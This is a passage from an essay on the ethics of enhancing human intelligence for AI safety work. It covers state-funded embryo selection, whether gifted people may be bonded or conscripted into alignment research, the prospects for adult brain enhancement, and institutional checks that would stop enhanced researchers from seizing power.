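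The hopeful case has precedents. When the United States began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, it needed to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, and government money for seismology soon rose enormously. A halt on AI would create a similar demand for people who could detect forbidden research. Governments could also pay people to leave dangerous work. In the 1990s, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a center in Moscow that gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, and that those with Western grants were less willing.

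A government can sign a treaty and secretly break it. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. Biological research was easy to pass off as medicine, and the state controlled where its scientists worked, what they published and whether they could travel. A government with that much control over AI researchers could assign them to a safety institute, but the same control would help it hide a laboratory working on AI capabilities.

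Researchers sometimes come to oppose the policies of the government they work for. Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, then came to fear the effects of nuclear testing and encouraged his government to accept the partial test ban of 1963. After he published an essay on disarmament and intellectual freedom in 1968, officials removed him from weapons work, and in 1980 they banished him to a closed city. An enhanced researcher who decided that her government's AI was unsafe would be in a far better position in a country where she could resign and say so.

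### What a state might ask for in return

So far parents have paid for embryo selection themselves. If a government paid, its clinics would have records of which children came from selected embryos, and it could find them without the difficulties a private fellowship faces. It might invite them to special schools. It might also say they owed it something, such as several years of public service, first refusal when they looked for a job, or a promise not to emigrate.

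In August 1972, the Soviet Union began requiring emigrants with degrees, most of them Jews going to Israel, to repay the state for their education. The bill could come to several years' wages. The government stopped collecting the charge the following year, after members of the US Congress threatened to withhold trade benefits. A similar charge would be harder to justify for people conceived at public expense, because the Soviet emigrants were adults who had attended the education they were billed for, while these people would have had no say in their treatment.

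The state might get its money back through taxes, without making any other claim on her. Suppose it spends $50,000 on IVF and embryo selection, and the girl gains seven IQ points that raise her pay by 7 percent. On a salary of $140,000, that is $9,800 a year. If she pays 35 percent tax on it, the state recovers its $50,000 in about fifteen years, ignoring interest. It would also gain from anything useful she did that her salary did not reflect.

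Young people might accept some service in exchange for help. Petrova and Sitnikova (2025) studied Russian attitudes to bringing back job assignment and found that people liked the idea of help with a first contract but wanted to be able to change jobs often. A government could meet both wishes by guaranteeing each graduate an offer of safety work and letting them turn it down.

A state can pay for fertility treatment without gaining a claim on the children. Israel funds IVF until a woman has two children, and children conceived this way have the same duties as everyone else. A country that wanted to fund embryo selection on the same terms could pass a law, before the first birth, stating that the funding creates no debt and barring schools, employers and the army from seeing the clinics' records.

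## Whether gifted adults may be directed to a cause

By 2049 the girl is 22. She is brilliant at mathematics but wants to teach the cello. She has heard the arguments about AI and turned down a well-paid safety post. People who fear AI may feel she is wasting an ability the world badly needs. They could appeal to her conscience, hold her to a contract or ask the government to draft her. Philosophers have argued about similar demands for decades, mostly demands on doctors.

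### The legal floor

Article 6 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) commits governments to recognizing everyone's right to earn a living by work "which he freely chooses or accepts". In *The Right to Work* (2005), the committee that monitors the covenant wrote that work contributes to people's development insofar as they choose or accept it freely. If a government ordered a gifted cellist to work in a laboratory, her job would not be the kind the article protects.

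The International Labour Organization (ILO), now a UN agency, deals with compulsion more directly. Its *Convention concerning Forced or Compulsory Labour* (1930) defines forced labor as work that someone extracts by threatening a penalty and that the worker has not volunteered for. The exceptions include military service, ordinary civic duties, supervised prison labor and emergencies such as wars, fires and earthquakes. The emergency clause also covers a "threatened calamity" and anything else that would endanger the existence of the population. The ILO's experts read this clause narrowly, as applying to a sudden event that calls for an immediate response, and they accept compulsory work only for as long as the event requires. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could argue that the clause describes the situation exactly, but alignment research that might take thirty years doesn't fit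 the experts' reading well.

The exception for military service covers only purely military work. A government could therefore find it easier to justify drafting the cellist for work on building AI weapons than for work on making civilian AI safe.

China has ratified both treaties, and the United States has ratified neither. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that it does not prohibit a military draft.

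### Who has a claim on a talent

Because nobody earns their natural talents, John Rawls concluded in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that gifted people should profit from them only in ways that also help those who were less lucky. He described this as an agreement to treat "the distribution of natural talents as a common asset". *Rawls and the Collective Ownership of Natural Abilities* (1990) quotes this phrase and takes him to suggest that talents are common property. If they were, the public might be entitled to decide how they are used. But Rawls later wrote that people own their own talents, and that the common asset is the variety of talents from which everyone can benefit. He also counted free choice of occupation among the essentials of a just constitution. On his view, the state may tax a successful researcher to help the poor, but it may not make her do research.

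Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, showed a problem with sharing talents as people might share land. He imagined shipwrecked people, each with the same amount of money, dividing up an island by auction. Suppose they also auctioned everyone's working time. The cellist could earn $200,000 a year as a researcher or $50,000 as a teacher, so other bidders would offer up to $200,000 for a year of her time, and she would have to match them to keep it. A colleague who could never earn more than $50,000 could buy back his own year for a quarter of the price. She would probably have to do research to pay for her own time, while he could teach. Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented and left labor out of the auction.

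*Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) denies that auctioning labor would enslave talented people in particular, and argues that leaving labor out of the auction gives them an advantage no egalitarian can justify. That may be a good argument for taxing them more, but it is a weaker one for directing their work.

Many liberals think there is an important difference between taxing people's income and directing their work. Kollar (2016), in *The Distinction Between Taxation and Public Service in the Debate on Emigration*, explains that, on this view, people have a strong right to control how they use their talents because they need it to lead lives of their own. Their right to the income is weaker because it depends on other people's cooperation. Blake (2016), in *Ethics, Politics, and Emigration*, adds that money is only a tool for pursuing whatever ends a person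 has, whereas an order to do a particular job replaces her ends with someone else's. The libertarian Robert Nozick rejected this distinction and argued that anyone who opposes forced labor should also oppose redistributive taxes.

### A duty that nobody may enforce

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, thought liberals asked too little of gifted people. His main example, which Berkey retells in *Productive Justice* (2026), is a woman who could be a doctor or a gardener. At equal pay she would rather garden, but she would practice medicine for more than twice the normal salary. She would enjoy medicine more than most people enjoy their jobs, so even at the normal salary she would be better off than most.

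Suppose a woman could be a doctor but would rather be a gardener if both jobs paid the same. Egalitarians want equal incomes, want her to help the sick, and want her to choose her own work. They seem to have to give up one of these. If everyone earns the same and she chooses freely, she will garden. Doubling her pay for medicine would make incomes unequal, and forcing her to be a doctor would take away her freedom. Cohen replied that egalitarians can have all three if she chooses medicine at the same pay as everyone else because she thinks it is right. He held that she would be wrong to refuse, and that the state would also be wrong to force her.

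Berkey describes two opposing objections. Paula Casal argues that a society where everyone felt bound by such a duty would lack real freedom of occupation. Cécile Fabre argues that if badly off people have a just claim to the doctor's help, Cohen has no good reason to say the state may not enforce that claim.

The cellist's case differs from the doctor's in two ways. The duty Cohen describes applies only if the more useful job leaves a person no worse off than others, so it would lapse if research made the cellist miserable. The doctor can also be fairly sure that she will help her patients, while an alignment researcher might spend thirty years on an idea that fails, though success could save far more people than any doctor treats. Cohen's argument gives the cellist a good reason to find out whether she could help, perhaps by trying the work for a few months, but it does not show that she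 must make it her career.

### Compulsory service for doctors

Lucas Stanczyk, a political philosopher, argued in a 2012 article that many liberals hold three beliefs that cannot all be true:

1. People do nothing unjust by choosing any legal job.
2. The state may not assign people to jobs, except to protect basic liberties, as in a defensive war.
3. Justice requires a society to provide more than liberties, including basic medical care.

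Suppose too few doctors will work in a poor region. If no doctor acts unjustly by staying away and the state may not send anyone, it is hard to see how the patients' lack of care could be an injustice. Higher pay might attract enough doctors, but a poor country cannot always match the salaries in rich ones, and perhaps no salary would persuade enough people.

Stanczyk gives up the second belief. He would sometimes allow a government to temporarily stop newly trained doctors from emigrating, or to require them to work where patients need them in return for free training. In his dissertation, *From Each* (2012), he rejects the view that a just state may never assign urgent jobs. He says compulsory service for doctors respects freedom of occupation, because anyone who objects can choose another profession.

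Berkey turns this last point against him. Suppose a country needs 1,000 new doctors a year and trains that many, but few will work in poor areas. The government introduces two years of compulsory service there, and 200 students choose other careers, leaving the country short of doctors. To guarantee enough, it might have to conscript people into medical school, which would not be free choice. Berkey would rather give up the first belief and accept that people can have a duty to do necessary work. A similar rule for safety research might encourage gifted teenagers to avoid mathematics or deliberately do badly in tests.

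Gillian Brock and Michael Blake disagree about doctors who train at public expense in poor countries and then leave. In *Responsibilities In An Unjust World*, Brock (2016) would let a poor but legitimate government require about a year of service if the country has a severe shortage and students sign a contract before they start training. People could buy their way out, and the state could seek compensation from those who left but not stop them at the border. Brock compares this to jury duty, which also interrupts people's plans for the sake of their fellow citizens' basic interests.

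Blake thinks the state may take a doctor's money but may not direct her work. Yet Carens (2016), in *Expanding the Brain Drain Debate*, could not find a policy that Brock endorses and Blake rejects, because both accept fair contracts. Brock, who is more willing to accept compulsion, asks for a short period of service from people who chose medicine and knew the terms. Her argument does not cover a whole career, or someone who never trained for the job.

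### Whether she owes a debt for her intelligence

Oberman (2016), in *Emigration in a Time of Cholera*, gives one reason why doctors may owe something in return for public training: they consumed resources that belonged to poor people, knowing that those people expected to benefit. But *Medical Brain Drain* argues that nobody can fairly accuse departing doctors of free-riding without also asking who is responsible for global inequality.

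The cellist's supposed debt is much weaker. Her parents paid for the embryo test, and she could not have accepted or refused it. Nozick argued that nobody may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Her case also differs from police protection, which a defender of the debt could cite as something people never requested but still owe taxes for. Police cost money every year, and everyone who benefits shares the bill, whereas the test was a single purchase that has already been paid for.

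It is also unclear why an adult who was selected as an embryo would owe anything in return. By the logic of the non-identity problem, the only benefit she got from selection was being born, which everyone else has had too. Editing an embryo's genes could be different, because the same person might have existed without the edit, but she still could not have agreed to it.

The cellist might owe her parents gratitude. Blake and Carens discuss John Williams's novel *Stoner*, in which a farming couple pay for their son to study agriculture and he becomes an English professor instead. Blake thinks the parents have no right to complain of injustice. Carens agrees that nobody should force the son to farm, but thinks it might matter whether he repaid the money or helped his parents another way. The cellist has a better defense than Stoner because he, unlike her, was old enough to decide whether to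 accept what his parents gave him. Even if she owed her parents something, they could not make her owe it to humanity instead.

A more promising argument bases her duty on her abilities, however she acquired them. A strong swimmer who sees a drowning child has a duty that a non-swimmer lacks, no matter who paid for the swimming lessons. Kollar doubts that greater talent by itself justifies heavier burdens, but she is discussing the general terms on which citizens cooperate, and a rescue seems different. If the argument works, it applies to everyone with the ability, whether or not anyone selected their embryo.

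Singling out enhanced people is hard to defend if enhancement adds only a few IQ points. A draft of enhanced people would miss most exceptionally able people, who would still be unenhanced, and very few of the people it took would be exceptional. It would also be unfair to conscript someone because of an average gain that she may not have received.

Special treatment could also be unfair to everyone else. If officials reserved the best training and the most influential AI posts for enhanced people, equally able people whose parents could not afford IVF would lose the chance to serve. A small group from mostly wealthy families would also have unusual power over a danger that everyone faces.

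### A bond signed at eighteen

Suppose that at eighteen she accepted $200,000 from the foundation for her degree and promised four years of safety work in return. American courts can make someone who breaks an employment contract pay damages, but they generally will not order that person to do the job. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that effectively let the state jail workers who took an advance on their wages and then quit. If she refused to do the safety work, the foundation could demand its money back but could not force her to do the research.

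In *Managing skilled migration* (2016), Stanczyk argues that an agreement to give up a basic liberty is never binding, even if you had other good options when you signed it. If you sign a contract to stay in someone's house for two years and then want to leave, nobody may keep you there. A government that withholds doctors' diplomas so that they cannot work abroad therefore needs a stronger justification than consent. Stanczyk thinks that other people's basic needs may provide one, although he says liberals have not yet explained the limits of that argument. It must have some, since many patients need kidneys and nobody thinks the state may take them by force.

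The cellist is free to quit only if she can afford to repay the money. On a teacher's salary of $50,000, she would owe four years' pay, while a graduate with rich parents could repay the debt easily. Stanczyk objects to schemes that bind only students too poor to refuse the money, and a safety bond could easily become one. The foundation could instead ask people who leave for 5 percent of their income for twenty years. The cellist would repay $50,000 in total, and someone earning $200,000 at an AI company would repay the full $200,000. Future musicians would then have less reason to stay, but the bond's main purpose is to keep people out of capabilities work.

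Brock's conditions suggest that the foundation should also shorten the term. She defends about a year of service to relieve a proven shortage. It is much harder to defend four years of work chosen by a funder who may be wrong about what helps, especially if the student signed to please parents who had prepared her for it since childhood.

### Telling her why her parents chose her

Suppose she signed nothing. When she is 22, her parents tell her they picked her embryo for its intelligence score, hoping she would help make AI safe, and they ask her to reconsider. They do not threaten her, so no law or liberal principle forbids the conversation.

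Carens similarly asks whether poor countries may teach children that people with special gifts have a particular obligation to serve the community, if the obligation is never enforced. He is sympathetic to the idea but says he has no clear answer. A doctor in a poor country could reasonably ask why she should bear this burden when doctors in rich countries do nothing. The cellist could ask the same about gifted people whose parents never selected them for a particular purpose.

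Parents who selected their daughter as an embryo to work on AI safety make two separate appeals when they ask her, at 22, to do it. The first is that the world needs people who can do this work. They could say that to any friend of hers with the same ability, and it deserves a serious answer. The second is that they chose her for it. She learns nothing about AI from this, and very little about her talent, because her mathematics by that age is much better evidence than a genetic test on a few embryonic cells. It mainly makes refusal feel like a betrayal. She may well have a right to know how her parents chose her, but they should tell her long before they want something from her.

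Even the better appeal has limits. Berkey thinks it implausible that people must do as much as possible of the most productive work open to them, and suggests that a fair share is enough. Oberman points out that people with a duty to help can sometimes choose how, as when a doctor abroad is able to send money home. The cellist might teach mathematics, donate part of her salary or spend two years in a laboratory. If alignment needs a few extraordinary minds, money is a poor substitute, and she would have a stronger reason to help if she had such a mind. Nobody can tell from her embryo score whether she does, and anyone making an honest appeal would tell her so. Blake adds that someone who hated the work might wrong herself by taking it up.

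### Conscription during an AI emergency

Suppose that in 2050 the government believes AI may kill everyone within five years. It has identified fifty people, including the cellist, who could together lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. All fifty have refused generous offers. With 10 billion people alive, that reduction would save 10 million lives on average. Drafting the fifty would make them spend five years in comfortable offices doing work they did not choose. Governments have sent millions of conscripts to die in wars with less at stake. Anyone who accepts a draft for national defense seems to have no good reason to reject this one.

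This argument is stronger than the case for drafting doctors, because the liberals in Stanczyk's puzzle already let the state assign work to protect basic liberties, and extinction would end everyone's liberties. Drafting people for their skills also has a precedent. In 1950, during the Korean War, the US Congress authorized a special draft of doctors and dentists up to age 50. The first in line were those who had trained at government expense or avoided service by studying, and had then served little or no time.

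Blake rejects forced labor even when the survival of humanity is at stake. In his example, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, only one woman, Julian, can still bear a child, and he thinks it would be wrong to force her to. Many people will agree about Julian, but pregnancy is a far greater invasion than office work, and Blake concedes that a critic could say so. In *What is wrong with the emergency justification of compulsory medical service?* (2017), Kollar argues that Blake's idea of an emergency is vague and that Blake allows too few restrictions on liberty.

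Under Oberman's more useful test, a government that restricts an important freedom to make one group help another needs convincing evidence that the restriction is necessary and will work. The burden must be proportionate to the harm it prevents, and the people coerced must have a duty to give that help in that way. The emergency draft easily meets the proportionality requirement, but it is much harder to find convincing evidence that it is necessary and would work.

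The government needs to know that the draft is more likely to help than to hurt, though it does not have to be certain of success, because even a small chance of saving everyone is worth a great deal. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the work lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and a 40 percent chance that it raises it by the same amount, perhaps by helping someone to build a more powerful AI. The expected gain falls from 10 million lives to 2 million. At even odds it is zero, however large the stakes. Critics have made a similar argument against Brock. *Productive justice and compulsory service* (2016) says she must show that doctors' departure worsens deprivation, that the gains from emigration do not make up for this harm, and that compulsory service would reduce the deprivation. *The missing evidence in favour of restricting emigration* (2017) also questions whether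 she has the evidence. Researchers know far more about what doctors do for patients than about which alignment research will prevent a catastrophe.

The draft must also be necessary. A government should first try banning dangerous capabilities work. The ban would apply to everyone, but it would leave them free to choose any other occupation, which a drafted cellist could not do. The government should also show the fifty people its evidence, because evidence strong enough to justify forcing them would probably persuade many of them to volunteer.

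### What conscripts can discover

People have sometimes done original work in jobs they were forced or pressured into, despite the common belief that nobody can have original ideas under orders. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev designed a successful Soviet bomber while he was a prisoner. During the Vietnam War, American doctors who faced the draft could serve instead at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research center, and many applied to stay out of the war. One of them, Robert Lefkowitz, had planned to practice medicine but became a researcher and later won a Nobel Prize. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that doctors who got into the program were about twice as likely to take research-focused jobs afterwards as similar applicants who did not.

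So a short draft might turn some reluctant people into committed researchers. But the doctors had competed for their places and could leave after two or three years. They were choosing between research and another kind of service, and research was clearly better for most of them, whereas the cellist would be choosing between research and the life she wants.

Unwilling workers are also unusually hard to supervise in alignment research. Test pilots could check whether Tupolev's bomber flew, and a hospital can check that a drafted doctor is treating patients, but no manager could tell whether the cellist had run out of ideas or was withholding them. She might even approve an unsafe plan because finishing the project would let her go home. Compulsion would be less risky for routine jobs, such as running standard tests, but those are the jobs that AI or paid volunteers could most easily do.

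### What else the power could do

Blake's last objection is about precedent. He compares forced labor to torture because people can imagine cases that would justify either, but should not trust real governments to decide when such a case has arisen. Officials who are allowed to do something in an emergency tend to claim that there is one. Oberman thinks Blake's comparisons are exaggerated, because international law never permits torture but lets governments limit many other freedoms when necessary. He is right about the law, and quarantine shows that a limited emergency power can be reasonable.

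A draft for AI safety work would be harder to limit than a quarantine. A government could secretly move conscripts from a safety laboratory to a weapons laboratory. Wars and epidemics usually end, but the danger from AI could last for decades, and legislators could keep renewing a two-year draft until it took up a conscript's whole career. Legislators could reduce these risks by choosing conscripts for proven skill, giving them the right to refuse work that makes AI more capable, and letting an independent court end the draft. However, a frightened government would be tempted to drop all three protections when conscripts most needed them.

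## Enhancing adults who are already committed to safety work

Another proposal is to enhance adults who already do safety work by choice. Its supporters would pick researchers of proven good character, ask whether they would like to be more intelligent, and enhance those who agree. This would avoid drafting gifted people who do not want to do the work, and it would not require steering a child or waiting twenty years for her to grow up.

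Enhancing adults appeals mainly because it saves time. In a 2023 interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he did not think there would be time for genetically engineered humans to help, though he added a "maybe". He still wanted people to work on enhancement, but called it a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long shot. In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, Denecke and Korpan (2023) proposed editing the brain cells of living adults because they feared that AGI would arrive before selected embryos grew up. They wanted to make alignment researchers smarter and then "kindly ask" them to solve alignment.

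On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set conditions for trusting enhanced researchers. They should be visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence should rise only slowly, and they should work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

### What doctors can do to an adult brain in 2026

Denecke and Korpan estimate that 10,000 to 24,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, with an average effect of about 0.2 IQ points each. They would edit many of these variants, mainly with prime editors, molecular tools that rewrite short stretches of DNA without cutting both strands. Tiny fat particles, like those in some Covid vaccines, would travel through the bloodstream to the brain, carrying the instructions for making the editors.

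They expect heavy losses along the way. About half the edits would succeed in a typical brain cell, and each would have half the effect it has in an embryo, because some of the genes mainly affect how the brain develops. The editors can reach about 90 percent of the variants, 2 percent are unsafe to touch, and stray edits would cost another 5 percent of the benefit. Multiplying these gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21

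so edits worth 30 IQ points in an embryo would be worth about 6 in an adult. Denecke and Korpan thought that genetic data from 3 million people, instead of 135,000, might raise the adult gain above 100 points. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is much less hopeful. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he puts the optimistic ceiling at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. That would still take a researcher from 145 to between 175 and 190, and only about one person in a billion is above 190.

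Nobody has shown that gene editing makes people more intelligent. *First patient receives prime editing therapy for Wilson's disease* (Delange, 2026) reports that in October 2026, a patient with Wilson's disease, which causes copper to build up in the body, became the first to receive prime editing in a trial for that condition. The treatment corrects one gene in liver cells, and most injected fat particles end up in the liver anyway. In *一种强大的基因编辑技术可直接在人体内修改DNA* (李, 2026), the biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha called delivery the real central challenge.

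The brain is much harder to reach. According to *Building CRISPR Gene Therapies for the Central Nervous System* (2024), nobody had yet begun a trial of CRISPR editing in the brain. The first attempt came in March 2025, when doctors in Shanghai treated a six-year-old girl whose developmental disorder came from one wrong letter of DNA. They infused trillions of viruses carrying an editor into her spinal fluid, and she died seven days later of a severe immune reaction (Borrell, 2026, *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*). All four monkeys in an earlier safety study had developed liver damage (Palmgren, 2026, *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death*). According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Gene therapy trial characterised by hype and hubris*, the girl reacted to the huge dose of virus, given with too little immune suppression, and not to the editing itself.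 Fat particles might avoid that danger, but to enhance an adult they would have to reach most of the brain's 200 billion cells and make hundreds or thousands of changes instead of one.

One commenter on Denecke and Korpan's proposal guessed that proving the concept in mice would take 10 to 20 years. If so, adult editing might not reach healthy volunteers until the 2040s, perhaps 10 to 15 years before the first strongly enhanced children finish university. AI could shorten the wait, and Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an AI halt made an exception for AI trained only on biology.

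Brain implants are further along, but the studies listed by Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, are all for people with disabilities, and none aims to improve reasoning. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies of controlling a computer or robotic arm, turning thoughts into words and, in future, restoring sight. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration let the company begin its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. More than 30 people had taken part in its studies by then, according to *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026).

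Benson-Tilsen says current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Even with enough connections, nobody knows how to program a computer to send back signals that would help someone think. He therefore prefers the idea of linking distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people. He thinks linking two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections, though he is unsure how much it would improve anyone's thinking.

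His overview also considers signaling molecules, chemicals that switch on whole networks of genes and might restore a childlike ability to learn in adults. He says he has not studied this enough to know whether it makes sense, and some learning windows may close permanently after childhood. The closest human evidence is a small 2013 trial in which Judit Gervain and colleagues found that men taking valproate, an epilepsy drug, learned to identify musical notes better than men taking a placebo. This is weak evidence that such a treatment could make someone a better alignment researcher.

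### Choosing people by character

If a treatment existed, someone would have to choose who received it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that people have at least "a chance" of telling who is truly kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an online post about enhancement through brain implants, suggests looking for long careers spent helping others and interviewing candidates' friends and relatives. A commenter suggested also looking for a record of keeping promises that required personal sacrifice when the person expected no reward. The post's writer agreed, but could name only Yudkowsky as someone who had clearly shown such commitment. A small community that judges the character of its own members may choose the people it already admires.

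Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, would have passed much of this test in early 2022. He had chosen a lucrative career to give the money away, and his charitable fund supported AI safety. In 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding FTX's customers.

Formal tests are not much better. Some employers give applicants integrity tests, which ask about honesty and past behavior. A 2012 meta-analysis by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between test scores and misconduct that employees admitted, but only 0.15 for misconduct that other people reported or employers recorded. The tests were also meant for ordinary jobs, and nobody can observe how a candidate would behave with abilities no human has had.

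Suppose that one candidate in ten would misuse great power, and that selectors reject 80 percent of these people but also 20 percent of the others. Out of 100 candidates, they would accept 72 trustworthy people and two dangerous ones. A team of 20 chosen from those accepted would have a 42 percent chance of including at least one dangerous member, compared with 88 percent if the selectors had picked at random. Screening is well worth doing, but the institution would still have to be able to withstand a dangerous member.

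### Whether they would still want to do safety work

Treatments that act on the brain can change what people want. Dopamine agonists, a class of drugs for Parkinson's disease, are a well-studied example. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behavior in 17 percent of those taking the drugs and 7 percent of the rest.

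Colleagues would probably notice if a researcher developed a gambling habit, but they might not notice if she became a little too sure of her own judgement or started to find capabilities problems more interesting than safety problems. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen warns that a method of enhancement could directly affect people's interests or values, and that extreme intelligence could make people overconfident about when to break rules. He compares greater ability without greater wisdom to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but still has a toddler's self-control.

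*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues the opposite, that people who understand their own minds better can notice and correct drift in their values. This seems right for changes a person would regard as mistakes, such as an addiction. But someone who has sincerely come to want something else may see nothing to correct.

The plan can tolerate some defections. Committed researchers already do good, however, so enhancing them has to improve on that. If a researcher does good *b* now, enhancement multiplies her effect by *k*, and a share *q* of the group then moves to capabilities work, where ordinary researchers do harm *h*, the average change is

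*k*[(1 − *q*)*b* − *qh*] − *b*

The table shows the largest share of people who could move before the enhancement did more harm than good, assuming nobody would have moved without it.

| Assumed harm | Enhancement doubles a person's effect | Enhancement multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = *b*/4 | 40% | 72% |
| *h* = *b* | 25% | 45% |
| *h* = 3*b* | 12.5% | 22.5% |

When *h* equals *b*, a plan that doubled the researchers' effect could lose up to a quarter of them and still break even. Enhancing children would require more than half of those who enter AI to choose safety work in the first place, which is a harder condition to meet.

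Slow enhancement would give colleagues time to spot changes and stop the treatment, but it would also use up much of the time that enhancing adults was supposed to save. Raising someone's IQ by 30 points in steps of five, with two years of observation after each step, would take twelve years. Stopping the treatment also might not be enough, because although doctors can switch off an implant, a gene edit in a neuron stays unless a second edit reverses it.

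### Consent from people who expect a catastrophe

Benson-Tilsen counts consent as an advantage of the adult methods, since babies cannot give it. But the first volunteers would be consenting to risks that nobody could describe well. The Shanghai parents received a consent form, but the girl's father told Borrell they had not realized "how unusual and dangerous" many of the arrangements were. In Science's *A fatal reaction* (2026), the bioethicist Hank Greely says it is easy to be "blinded by hope", whether for a child, a research project or a company.

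Safety researchers would have another reason to accept too much risk. A volunteer who believes that her enhancement would cut the chance of human extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point expects to save 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. By comparison, almost any danger to herself looks acceptable. Even if she is sincere and fully understands the danger, her willingness is poor evidence that the trial is reasonable, so someone who does not share her hopes should set the maximum risk.

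A safety researcher may feel that she cannot refuse enhancement. Her friends, employer and funder may all belong to the same small field, and some of her colleagues may already have volunteered. Hospitals have seen the same problem in people who donate a kidney to a relative. American transplant programs must give each living donor an independent advocate, and if a donor changes her mind, many will tell the family only that she was unsuitable. An enhancement trial could copy both practices, and funders could promise never to ask who had volunteered.

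Caution would help the plan as well as the volunteers. Jesse Gelsinger died at 18 in an American gene therapy trial in 1999, and according to Science, his death discouraged research in the field for nearly a decade. Hiding a death would not solve this problem. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) reports that the Shanghai trial's lead scientist concealed the girl's death and lost his job after a government investigation.

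### Keeping the treatment for a chosen few

Choosing people by character works only if everyone else has to wait. Benson-Tilsen doubts that such a restriction could work, and he also objects to it on moral grounds. He thinks anyone who invents an effective method has a strong moral reason to share it, and that withholding it would cause a great deal of justified conflict. He does not think the inventor must share it immediately. He thinks the case for equal access is strongest for reprogenetics, where he would expect such access once the expensive early development is over.

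A supporter can reply that an early trial has to be small, and that if there are only 20 places, giving them to safety researchers seems no less fair than giving them to whoever can pay. This is a good answer for the first few years, provided the organizers promise wider access later and keep the promise.

The head start might be short, though. Healthy researchers should not be the first to receive a risky brain treatment. One participant in the discussion of Denecke and Korpan's plan suggested starting with a brain disease caused by a single gene, then trying severe depression that no other treatment had helped. After that, only the genetic predictor of intelligence would remain untested. But by then hospitals in several countries might know how to edit brains, and an AI company could pay for its staff to be treated abroad. AI developers might get implants first, since Musk controls both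 Neuralink and an AI company.

### Preventing a seizure of power

The hope in *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is that an enhanced person would carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from AI. Anyone able to do that could probably also take power, and the writer admits that the plan depends on trusting someone to be good. Yudkowsky and Soares have a large group of researchers in mind. They call worries about a power grab entirely reasonable but do not describe the institution that would prevent one.

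Such an institution would need to ensure that the enhanced researchers could not act alone. They could design an AI, for example, while a separate body decided whether to build it and another controlled the computers. None of these bodies should choose the researchers, because a company would be tempted to pick people useful to its business, and a government might prefer people loyal to it. A selection board could include people from rival countries and people who doubt that AI is dangerous.

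The reviewers would still have to judge work by people far more intelligent than themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a similar objection to handing alignment to AI, but they think relying on enhanced humans is much safer because enhanced humans would have the same basic brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. That difference is real, but it helps reviewers only if the researchers are honest, which character screening cannot guarantee.

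Reviewers could get some help from a second enhanced team that works separately and has the power to block the first team's design. The two teams would need to come from different countries and schools of thought, so that they would be less likely to make the same errors or agree to take control together.
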